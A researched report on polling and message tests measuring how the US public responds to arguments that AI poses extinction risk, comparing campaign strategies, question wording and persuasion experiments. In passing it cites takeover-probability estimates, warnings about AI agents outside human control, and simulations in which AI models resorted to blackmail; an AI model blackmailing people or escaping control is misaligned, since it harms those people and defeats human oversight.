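# Polling and message-testing evidence on public receptiveness to AI risk arguments

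## Three views of what the public will accept

Public receptiveness to AI risk arguments is how ready ordinary people are to accept, and act on, claims that advanced artificial intelligence could do grave harm. The gravest claim is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Specialists had debated this risk for years, but it reached a mass audience only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters began to ask the public about the danger, and groups that want governments to slow or regulate AI began to test which arguments persuade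 people. Most of the resulting evidence comes from the United States.

Campaigners and scholars interpret the polling and message-testing evidence in three ways. Some hold that the public already accepts the extinction argument and should hear it stated plainly. Others would lead with harms that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children from chatbots. A third group thinks concern about AI is widespread but too weak to influence politics.

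### Why campaigners want the evidence

A campaign with a small staff has to choose between addressing the public and addressing narrower audiences, such as officials, AI researchers or AI companies. Noah Wilson, a campaigner who has run a small study of explanatory texts, argues for the public. He thinks companies in a race will not slow down on their own, and that safety research will probably not catch up before one of them builds an AI with human-level general abilities. Political pressure could give that research more time, and governments tend to act after public concern has risen. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the same priority with rough estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He puts the chance that AI systems take over at about 45% in something like today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are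 trying to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement. These figures are guesses at how much political will would reduce the risk, and they don't address whether the public can provide it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Its staff agreed about the danger and the remedy but disagreed about whom they were addressing and what would persuade those people. Howe recounts in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that by spring 2024 this had become a major obstacle to publishing anything. Senior staff knew the mistakes that clever, technical readers tend to make, while newer writers had taught hard ideas to mainstream audiences, and each group doubted the other's methods. The team resolved some of these disagreements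 through discussion and turned to experiments, including rapid message tests, for the rest.

### Opinion, intensity and salience

The political scientist Thomas Patterson, in *Transcript: Public Opinion Lecture*, distinguishes three properties of an opinion that a single percentage hides. Direction is whether someone favours or opposes something, intensity is how strongly they feel about it, and salience is how high it ranks among the issues they care about or vote on. Someone may detest genetically modified food and still rank it low, and officials risk little by neglecting low-ranked issues.

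Patterson uses US gun control as an example. More Americans have wanted stricter controls than have wanted gun rights to take priority, yet Congress let a ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004 and rejected a new one in 2013. The larger side lost because its views were less intense and the issue was rarely salient. Opponents of control were much more likely to write to an official or give money, and people rarely named gun violence among the country's biggest problems except in the months after a mass shooting.

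*Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (Miller and Peterson 2004) reviews experiments that separated an issue's importance to the country from its personal importance to the respondent. People who considered an issue personally important wrote letters, gave money to lobbying groups, went to meetings and voted on it. Believing that an issue mattered for the nation did not lead people to do any of these things. A respondent can therefore sincerely tell a pollster that AI is a grave national problem and never do anything about it. The usual survey question asks for the most important problem facing the country, so it measures the kind of importance that is less predictive of action.

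### Polls, panels and message tests

How pollsters find their respondents also matters. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from the population, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Most US online panels of this kind start by drawing home addresses at random and mailing invitations. An opt-in panel is made up of people who have signed up to answer online surveys, often for small rewards, and the pollster weights their answers to resemble the population. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) is a typical example. The institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states through web panels and weighted them by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and whether they had passed attention checks.

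Weighting can correct the mix of people in a sample, but it can't make them answer honestly. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six samples of about 5,000 US adults each with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys. The opt-in samples missed by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Much of the opt-in error came from "bogus respondents", who make little effort and mostly answer yes regardless of the question, which is a particular problem for polls that ask people to agree with a startling statement. AI bots now add to the problem. Pew estimates that a fraudster with five bots could in theory earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, compared with $22 from Pew's own panel. Probability panels have a different bias, because people who agree to join them are unusually civic-minded. They overstated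 turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, and the opt-in samples did better on that measure.

Even with a good sample, a poll only estimates how many people hold an opinion when asked. A message test shows people arguments or slogans and measures which they prefer or which change their answers. Preference and change are easy to confuse. In a best-worst test, respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. This produces a ranking, but the top message may still change nobody's mind. A survey experiment comes closer to measuring change because researchers assign different texts to people at random, which lets them attribute differences in the answers to the texts. To learn whether a text changes answers at all, and not just whether it beats the alternatives, they also need a group that reads nothing relevant.

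### Telling the public plainly

Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 with a poll. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, most voters in both parties already feared catastrophe from AI and wanted to slow it down. The institute planned to use frequent surveys to show politicians that they had an electoral reason to act, and to press them to do so. While much public discussion then centred on jobs, the institute focused on extinction and other catastrophic outcomes. Its founders conceded that AI was less salient than other political topics, which they attributed to the technology's modest effects so far. The institute was still making its case three years later in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

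Colson argues from what voters already think, while MIRI starts from how large a change it wants. The communications strategy that its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, published in May 2024 aims to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Duleba expects the compromises of ordinary lawmaking to weaken any such measure until it is useless. She thinks legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that AI smarter than humans, built without a way to make it safe, would kill everyone, "including their children". The strategy is aimed mainly at policymakers and their staff. The public matters because elected officials want to please constituents, and because a demand that many people voice becomes respectable to discuss even before it is popular.

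Duleba gives three reasons for bluntness. The first is that other groups already take the diplomatic line, often while agreeing with MIRI in private, so no one is taking the candid one. The second is that audiences recognise political manoeuvring and have grown numb to it. The third is that a softened message cannot motivate such a drastic measure. She accepts that MIRI may lose invitations in the short term.

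Nate Soares of MIRI extended the argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He writes that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds embarrassed by the danger teaches others to find it embarrassing. He also argues that a mild demand can undercut a dire warning. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and which the governor vetoed. Soares thinks politicians naturally doubted that people who feared everyone might die would ask for so little, and took the bill for an attempt by established firms to shut out rivals. A friend of his who helped draft the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares grants that the episode fits both accounts.

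His positive evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The pair approached seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But these readers had agreed to read the book, some of them through friends of friends, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The praise is decent evidence that blunt speech does not repel well-informed readers, but it does not show how voters with no interest in the subject would react to the same words.

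### Leading with present harms

The fullest argument against that approach comes from people who share the worry about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is a paper from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and two partner organisations. It observes that years of prominent warnings have produced no mass mobilisation and offers three psychological reasons.

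People avoid thoughts of their own death. This argument rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their existing picture of the world. A slogan that says everyone will die gets attention but triggers that defence, so people dismiss it. People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are educated and know about the bias. Much of the urgency about AI depends on such growth, since the fear is that AI systems will speed up the making of better AI systems. A scenario built on it feels unreal to someone who expects steady change. Lastly, people engage with information they can connect to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films depict one, but they make it look like a matter for superheroes.

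*The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it shifted public opinion on an equally large danger. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that millions of them remembered bombed cities.

Two of these mechanisms imply opposite advice for campaigners. If the extinction argument fails because it is too remote, a campaigner should make it vivid and personal, as MIRI does when it mentions the listener's children, but if it fails because death frightens people into denial, vividness will make things worse. The authors acknowledge that they inferred all three effects from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

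They recommend starting with harms people can picture. Any parent can easily imagine a case like the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family sued OpenAI, and people tend to think an event is more likely when an example comes readily to mind. Worries about work involve people's sense of their own worth as well as their pay. Their own message test supports this advice, since messages about jobs and children did best.

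The political part of the argument is that worries about different harms add up to "policy demand", much as air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single environmental agenda. A legislature that wants to prevent suicides linked to chatbots may require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers. Each of those rules would also help against far worse dangers, and regulators would already have experience enforcing them. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First adds that people who talk about their jobs may also believe in the larger danger.

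This part of the argument is the most useful and the least certain. A legislature could just as easily go no further than age limits for chatbots, and satisfied voters would stop pressing for more. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the environmental comparison a heuristic and saying the outcome depends on campaigners deliberately tying each harm to general rules. The coalition would also be loose. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers who write about superhuman AI.

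### Wide concern, weak pressure

Even if most people do worry about AI, political science gives reasons to expect little to come of it. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summed up a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan this way: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When few voters are paying attention, companies win through lobbying and because legislators and reporters respect their expertise. Morgan and Ibsen, in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, explain part of that respect by noting that governments need firms' knowledge to understand complex, technical situations. Few industries fit that description better than AI. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, also stresses that the public has a finite attention span and can discipline politicians on only a few issues at once.

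As part of the same theory, Culpepper argues that groups with less money can win when they attract public attention, chiefly through the media. Trippenbach and colleagues accept the whole diagnosis and treat it as the reason to campaign.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that building such a movement could do more harm than good. He accepts that the public is sympathetic to AI safety, and credits that sympathy with helping to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He argues that it worked because senators thought it was genuine. Once well-funded groups start to organise it, opponents can call it manufactured and discount even the part that is real. He also argues that a movement needs simple, fixed demands, whereas useful safety rules change with the technology, and that a movement that loses its focus can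 be taken over by stronger causes, such as general hostility to big companies. He would rather see experts negotiate and narrow groups represent narrow constituencies.

Leicht goes further in a later essay, *Seductive Salience*. He argues that once AI becomes a major political issue, the economic mood will decide policy more than the policy's merits will, so advocates should keep measures that need precision out of public debate. He concedes that this delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives deserve a chance to work out a solution before voters judge it. This defence assumes that the companies will bargain in good faith without public attention. Culpepper's work gives some reason to doubt that, and Leicht himself says it is rational for advocates to raise the salience of AI if industry refuses to compromise.

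### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to three questions, each of which depends on different evidence. One is whether the poll numbers reflect settled opinion. Miller and Peterson describe an influential model in which people have mixed thoughts about most issues and base their answers on whichever come to mind first. A question that mentions extinction may therefore help produce the fear it measures, whereas Colson's strategy depends on people already having that fear.

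Another question is which arguments change minds. MIRI and Seismic predict opposite reactions when an ordinary person hears the extinction argument at full strength, and a well-designed survey experiment could test which prediction is right.

The last question is whether concern becomes political pressure, which depends on whether worried people write to officials, donate and vote, and whether officials expect them to. Citing a Republican pollster, Mills (2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*) reported that AI had little effect on votes in the US midterm elections of November 2026, but that voters still wanted a crackdown on it.

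## What the polls show, and how wording changes the answer

In March 2023 one pollster found that a third of Americans wanted AI development to slow down. In July another found that nearly three-quarters of American voters did. Opinion may have moved a little in those four months, but most of the gap probably comes from the different answer choices the two pollsters offered. The same problem affects almost every figure on this subject. Pollsters agree fairly well on which way Americans lean, but much less on how many lean that way or how strongly.

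### The first polls, in 2023

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) based its launch on an online YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, conducted from 18 to 21 July 2023. Its press release compared the 72% who wanted to slow AI down with the 8% who wanted to speed it up, but those numbers come from different questions. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, lists the full results. Given a plain choice, 72% of voters wanted to slow down and 12% wanted to move more quickly. After reading brief arguments, 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported the 82% and the 8%.

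The release also gives two figures for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% in the headline and 86% in the list of findings. The full results support 86%, made up of 28% who thought it extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Another 7% answered "not at all". The scale had three grades of likely and only one of unlikely, which made a high total easy to reach, and 53% chose one of the top two grades. On trust, 82% agreed that "tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" and 13% disagreed.

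AIPI reported a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If a pollster draws a sample at random, the result should fall within the margin of the true figure about 95 times in 100. The margin is wider for subgroups (nearly six points for 300 people) and for the difference between two polls, where two margins of 3.3 combine to about 4.7. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so the stated margin covers only part of the possible error. No margin covers the effect of wording. The same 1,001 voters split 62% to 26% when AIPI asked whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed". Depending on the question quoted, a headline about this one survey could report 62%, 72% or 82%.

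Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also does policy work, asked more about how strongly people felt this concern. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, surveyed 2,444 adults in April through Prolific, an opt-in panel. After adjusting the answers to match the US population, they estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it. They also found that 72% worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, while fewer than 10% worried a lot.

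In June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. An estimated 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Daily worry about AI had hardly changed since April, with 68% worrying at most a little. People could therefore agree with the statement while giving AI very little thought, which weakens the case for a strategy that assumes the public is already alarmed.

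A follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% mentioned more important priorities, often climate change. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Some believed people would keep AI under control (8.8%) or pointed to its benefits (also 8.8%). Many dissenters objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and some of them still wanted AI monitored, so the 26% is a poor estimate of how many people think AI is safe.

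### Slowing, pausing and extinction

The lower figure for slowing AI comes from the British firm Public First, which polled 2,052 US adults online in March 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes another 2023 survey, which asked people what they thought of the current pace of AI rather than of a policy.

| Survey | Answers offered | Slower | Middle | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
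| AIPI, July 2023 | "slow down the development and deployment" of AI, or "more quickly develop and deploy" it | 72% | none | 12% |
| Public First, March 2023 | slow, continue around the same pace, or accelerate | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIMS, 2023 | too fast, fine, or too slow | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |

Public First and AIPI found almost the same share in favour of going faster. Nearly all the difference was in the share who chose "slow down", which suggests that many people who pick that answer from two options would choose the present pace if it were offered. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because AIPI surveyed voters while Public First surveyed all adults, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement between the two polls. Still, neither difference seems likely to have doubled the share choosing "slow down".

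The poll questions about a pause differ in more ways. In spring 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in some AI development, and pollsters described the letter to respondents differently.

| Survey | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023, 20,810 people | a message in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% | 13% |
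| YouGov, 11 April 2023, 1,000 citizens | a modified question on the same pause | 58% | 23% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023, 2,444 adults | that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed | 51% | 25% |

One YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Elsey and Moss removed the number to avoid hinting at the expected answer, and added the opposing view. They think this more neutral framing may explain their lower result. However, YouGov still found 60% in favour and 21% against when it included a short statement of opposition, so the opposing view alone can't explain the gap. The different samples or answer options may have contributed. Under all these wordings, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

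Questions about extinction are the most sensitive to wording. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 44% thought this at least somewhat likely. YouGov set no time limit. When Elsey and Moss specified one, 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. They also note that "concerned" can refer to how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious the respondent feels. A person can therefore reasonably be concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely.

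Answers are also hard to interpret when polls ask for a number. In Rethink Priorities' June survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride et al., 2023) reports that around half of Public First's respondents put the chance over the next hundred years below 1%. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's real estimates, if they have any, must be far below 15%, because the same public ranks several other dangers above AI. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

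### Do sponsors inflate the numbers?

AIPI campaigns for regulation, so critics may suspect it of choosing questions that produce alarming answers. Three organisations asked about the same sentence, the Center for AI Safety's statement, within two months, which allows a fairly direct check. AIPI found 70% agreement among voters, Rethink Priorities found 59% among adults, and YouGov, in its own poll, found 55% among adults. The gap between AIPI's figure and the others is larger than chance would explain. Part of it may come from surveying only voters, and part from the other questions about AI dangers in AIPI's survey.

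The gap is wider on extinction. AIPI reported that 76% of voters were concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race, compared with 46% in YouGov's poll three months earlier. The response scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap. AIPI again offered three levels of concern and only one of unconcern, but 43% of its respondents chose "extremely" or "very", while only 18% of YouGov's chose "very".

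Some people's tendency to agree with any statement can also distort agree-or-disagree questions, as two Ipsos polls illustrate. In April 2023 Ipsos asked how much people trusted companies to develop AI carefully, and 75% answered "a little" or "not at all". In July it asked whether people agreed that they trusted certain companies to keep their promises to the White House on responsible development, and 48% agreed while 42% disagreed. The promises may have reassured some people, but the tendency to agree would also have raised the share expressing trust. AIPI's statement about executives was negative, so the same tendency would have raised the 82% who agreed with it, though probably not by much, given the 75% that Ipsos found on an ordinary scale.

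Pollsters with no stake in AI safety have also found large majorities for caution when they offered only two options. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten registered voters chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, even though that wording gave people a reason to prefer speed. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, the 2025 Axios Harris poll found that 77% preferred getting AI right, even if progress is slower, and 23% preferred moving fast. Independent polling found a smaller majority than AIPI did on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, from September 2023, reports that 71% thought AI's potential risks outweighed its benefits, while 29% feared that too much caution would sacrifice those benefits. The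 Washington Times (2026) reports that when NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question in early 2026, 57% said the risks outweighed the benefits and 34% said the reverse.

The options a poll offers matter most for the strongest demands. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Quinnipiac University offered four positions in September 2026, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only proposal seem to prefer a milder option when one is offered.

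Sponsorship and loose wording have therefore inflated some headline figures, in a few cases by ten points or more, but they did not create the majority in favor of caution. These comparisons can't show whether sponsors publish selectively. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may decide whether to release a survey after seeing its results, and the same concern could apply to any sponsor with a cause.

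### Opinion in 2026

The surveys least open to these objections use random samples and repeat the same question. Pew Research Center (2023) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It shuffles the first two answers and always puts "equally both" last. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023, when Pew surveyed 11,201 adults. In June 2026, among 3,488 adults, it was again 52%, with 9% more excited and 37% equally both. Nearly all the growth in general concern on this measure thus came in the months after ChatGPT's release, with no visible increase over the next three years despite rapid progress in AI.

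Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared Pew's result with surveys by Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, excluding opt-in polls. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, although the questions ranged from personal feelings to AI's effect on society. Offering a middle answer mostly reduces the share of people who answer positively. Only 9% chose the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle one. In Quinnipiac's March survey, which did not, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good.

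*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. They interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. People could easily have chosen the middle answer, so this is much better evidence of a majority than AIPI's 72%. But the survey measures dissatisfaction with the pace and doesn't show how many would support a particular law to slow it.

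In September, Quinnipiac asked a national sample: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned and 11% not at all. Unlike AIPI, Quinnipiac offered as many unconcerned answers as concerned ones, but the phrase "could potentially" lets people say they are concerned even if they think the threat is unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a May and June survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

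CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which fits Quinnipiac's figures of 47% and 30%.

### A partisan split

In 2023, fear of AI differed little by party. AIPI found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and Elsey and Moss found no party difference in support for a pause. YouGov has since found a clear divide between liberals and conservatives. According to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

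The partisan gap depends on the question. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gap was smaller in Pew's June survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans, in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September.

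Opposing shifts among Democrats and Republicans can cancel out in a national total. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it stood at 46%. Over the same period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency changed hands in between, so some people may be judging AI partly by who is in charge of it. The parties were closer on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict rules.

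### After the September warnings

The September polls followed a burst of public warnings, including some about AI agents outside human control, and their results may partly reflect the news of those weeks. YouGov reported that concern was rising quickly in the United States, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked YouGov's British survey to the same warnings. Gallup (2026) had already found in May that American attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

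The broader measures hardly moved in September. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or good, 55% said harm and 34% said good in March, compared with 53% and 34% in September, a change well within sampling error. Dissatisfaction with the pace of AI was also high before the warnings. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a June Pew study in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Pew and AP-NORC are different pollsters, so their figures don't form a trend, but together they show no sign of a jump.

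Fear of extinction may have followed a different pattern. YouGov compared 2023 with September 2026, so the rise among liberals could have come at any point in those three years. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, after the first wave of warnings, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good". Opinion was still negative a month later, but the question was about society in general, so the result can't show whether fear for human survival had lasted. To find that out, YouGov or Quinnipiac would have to repeat its September question in a quieter month.

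## Which arguments change minds in tests

Researchers and campaign groups have run about a dozen tests relevant to the disagreement between MIRI and the Seismic Foundation over the extinction argument. Some tests measured which message people prefer, and others compared people's answers to the same question before and after they saw an argument. The most informative tests compared groups that had read different texts.

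### Which message people prefer

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues gave 1,063 Americans a best-worst test of 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the best and worst of four randomly chosen messages each time, so each message appeared about three times per person and about 3,500 times overall. A simple score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Because people have to choose between messages, they can't rate them all highly, as they often do on ordinary scales.

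Jobs ranked first among the themes, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18–24-year-olds. The authors concluded that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. For example, suppose 100 people compare four messages. Researchers then show each message to a separate group of 100 and count how many sign a petition. Another 100 people read no message, and 40 of them sign.

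| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score | Signers, if every message works | Signers, if none works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 5 | +45 | 60 | 40 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +20 | 58 | 40 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 | 54 | 40 |
| Extinction | 5 | 60 | −55 | 50 | 40 |

Best-worst scores rank messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them changes minds. Respondents pick a worst message each time they pick a best one, so the scores add up to zero and some message has to score badly. The scores would be the same whether every message brought in extra signatures (ten, say, for the extinction message, which ranks last) or none did, not even the jobs message, which ranks first. People may also find the jobs message compelling because they already believe it, in which case hearing it would change little.

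The Seismic test also calls for caution because it had only three messages per theme, so one bad message could sharply lower a theme's average. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without one very weak message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. Seismic's focus groups also raise a doubt about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. An aversion to thinking about death can't fully explain why existential risk came last, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind and did better, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

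A British survey, *UK Compass*, also compared ways of presenting AI regulation. Only one, a promise to rein in the power of tech billionaires, appealed to both Green voters and supporters of the right-wing Reform UK. This is useful for building a coalition, but it too shows only which message people prefer.

### Asking the same people twice

Studies that measure people's opinions before and after they see an argument find much less change than studies that ask people whether their opinions have changed. Wilson's pilot study asked about change directly. Participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Such answers may overstate the change, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

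*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on four rounds of a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2024 with about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a new estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3%. In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them.

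One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, presented as showing that AI might threaten humanity but saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument, but it was the third worst at raising estimates. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy", and the decoy result could be partly noise. Still, the result is a direct reason to doubt that the messages people call compelling, as they did in Seismic's test, are the ones that change their minds.

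*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a larger shift in views at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares summarised the argument of his book in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

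The median overstates the shift. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest didn't change them.

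The participants had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them already put the risk at about 50% or more. They filled in the second survey right after an hour with an author of both the book and the study. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from a wish to be agreeable.

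### Comparing groups at random

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that reading could change views at all, they added a packet about severe risks, with seven to eight pages of excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. They randomly assigned Americans with no background in computer science to this packet or one of four neutral ones. After excluding people who failed a reading test, they had 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the severe-risk packet.

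| View, on a five-point scale | Severe-risk group, before | Severe-risk group, after | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The neutral groups became slightly more positive about AI and about safety testing. Relative to these groups, the severe-risk packet shifted attitudes by about half a point on both. This is a large effect for one session, but few people will read eight pages on AI and take a test on them.

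The last row shows why a comparison group matters. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the severe-risk group, and for loss of control they found it inconclusive. The questions after the reading were more extreme than those before it (one asked whether people might become unable to switch AI off), and agreement fell in every group. It fell least in the severe-risk group, which had read eight pages of warnings. That group started at about the same level as the others and finished higher than all four neutral groups, so the packet probably did increase fear of losing control.

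The largest experiments tested the common objection that the extinction argument distracts people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

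Reading the existential headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the third, larger experiment. People continued to think immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. A campaign can therefore probably mention extinction without making its audience care less about jobs or deepfakes.

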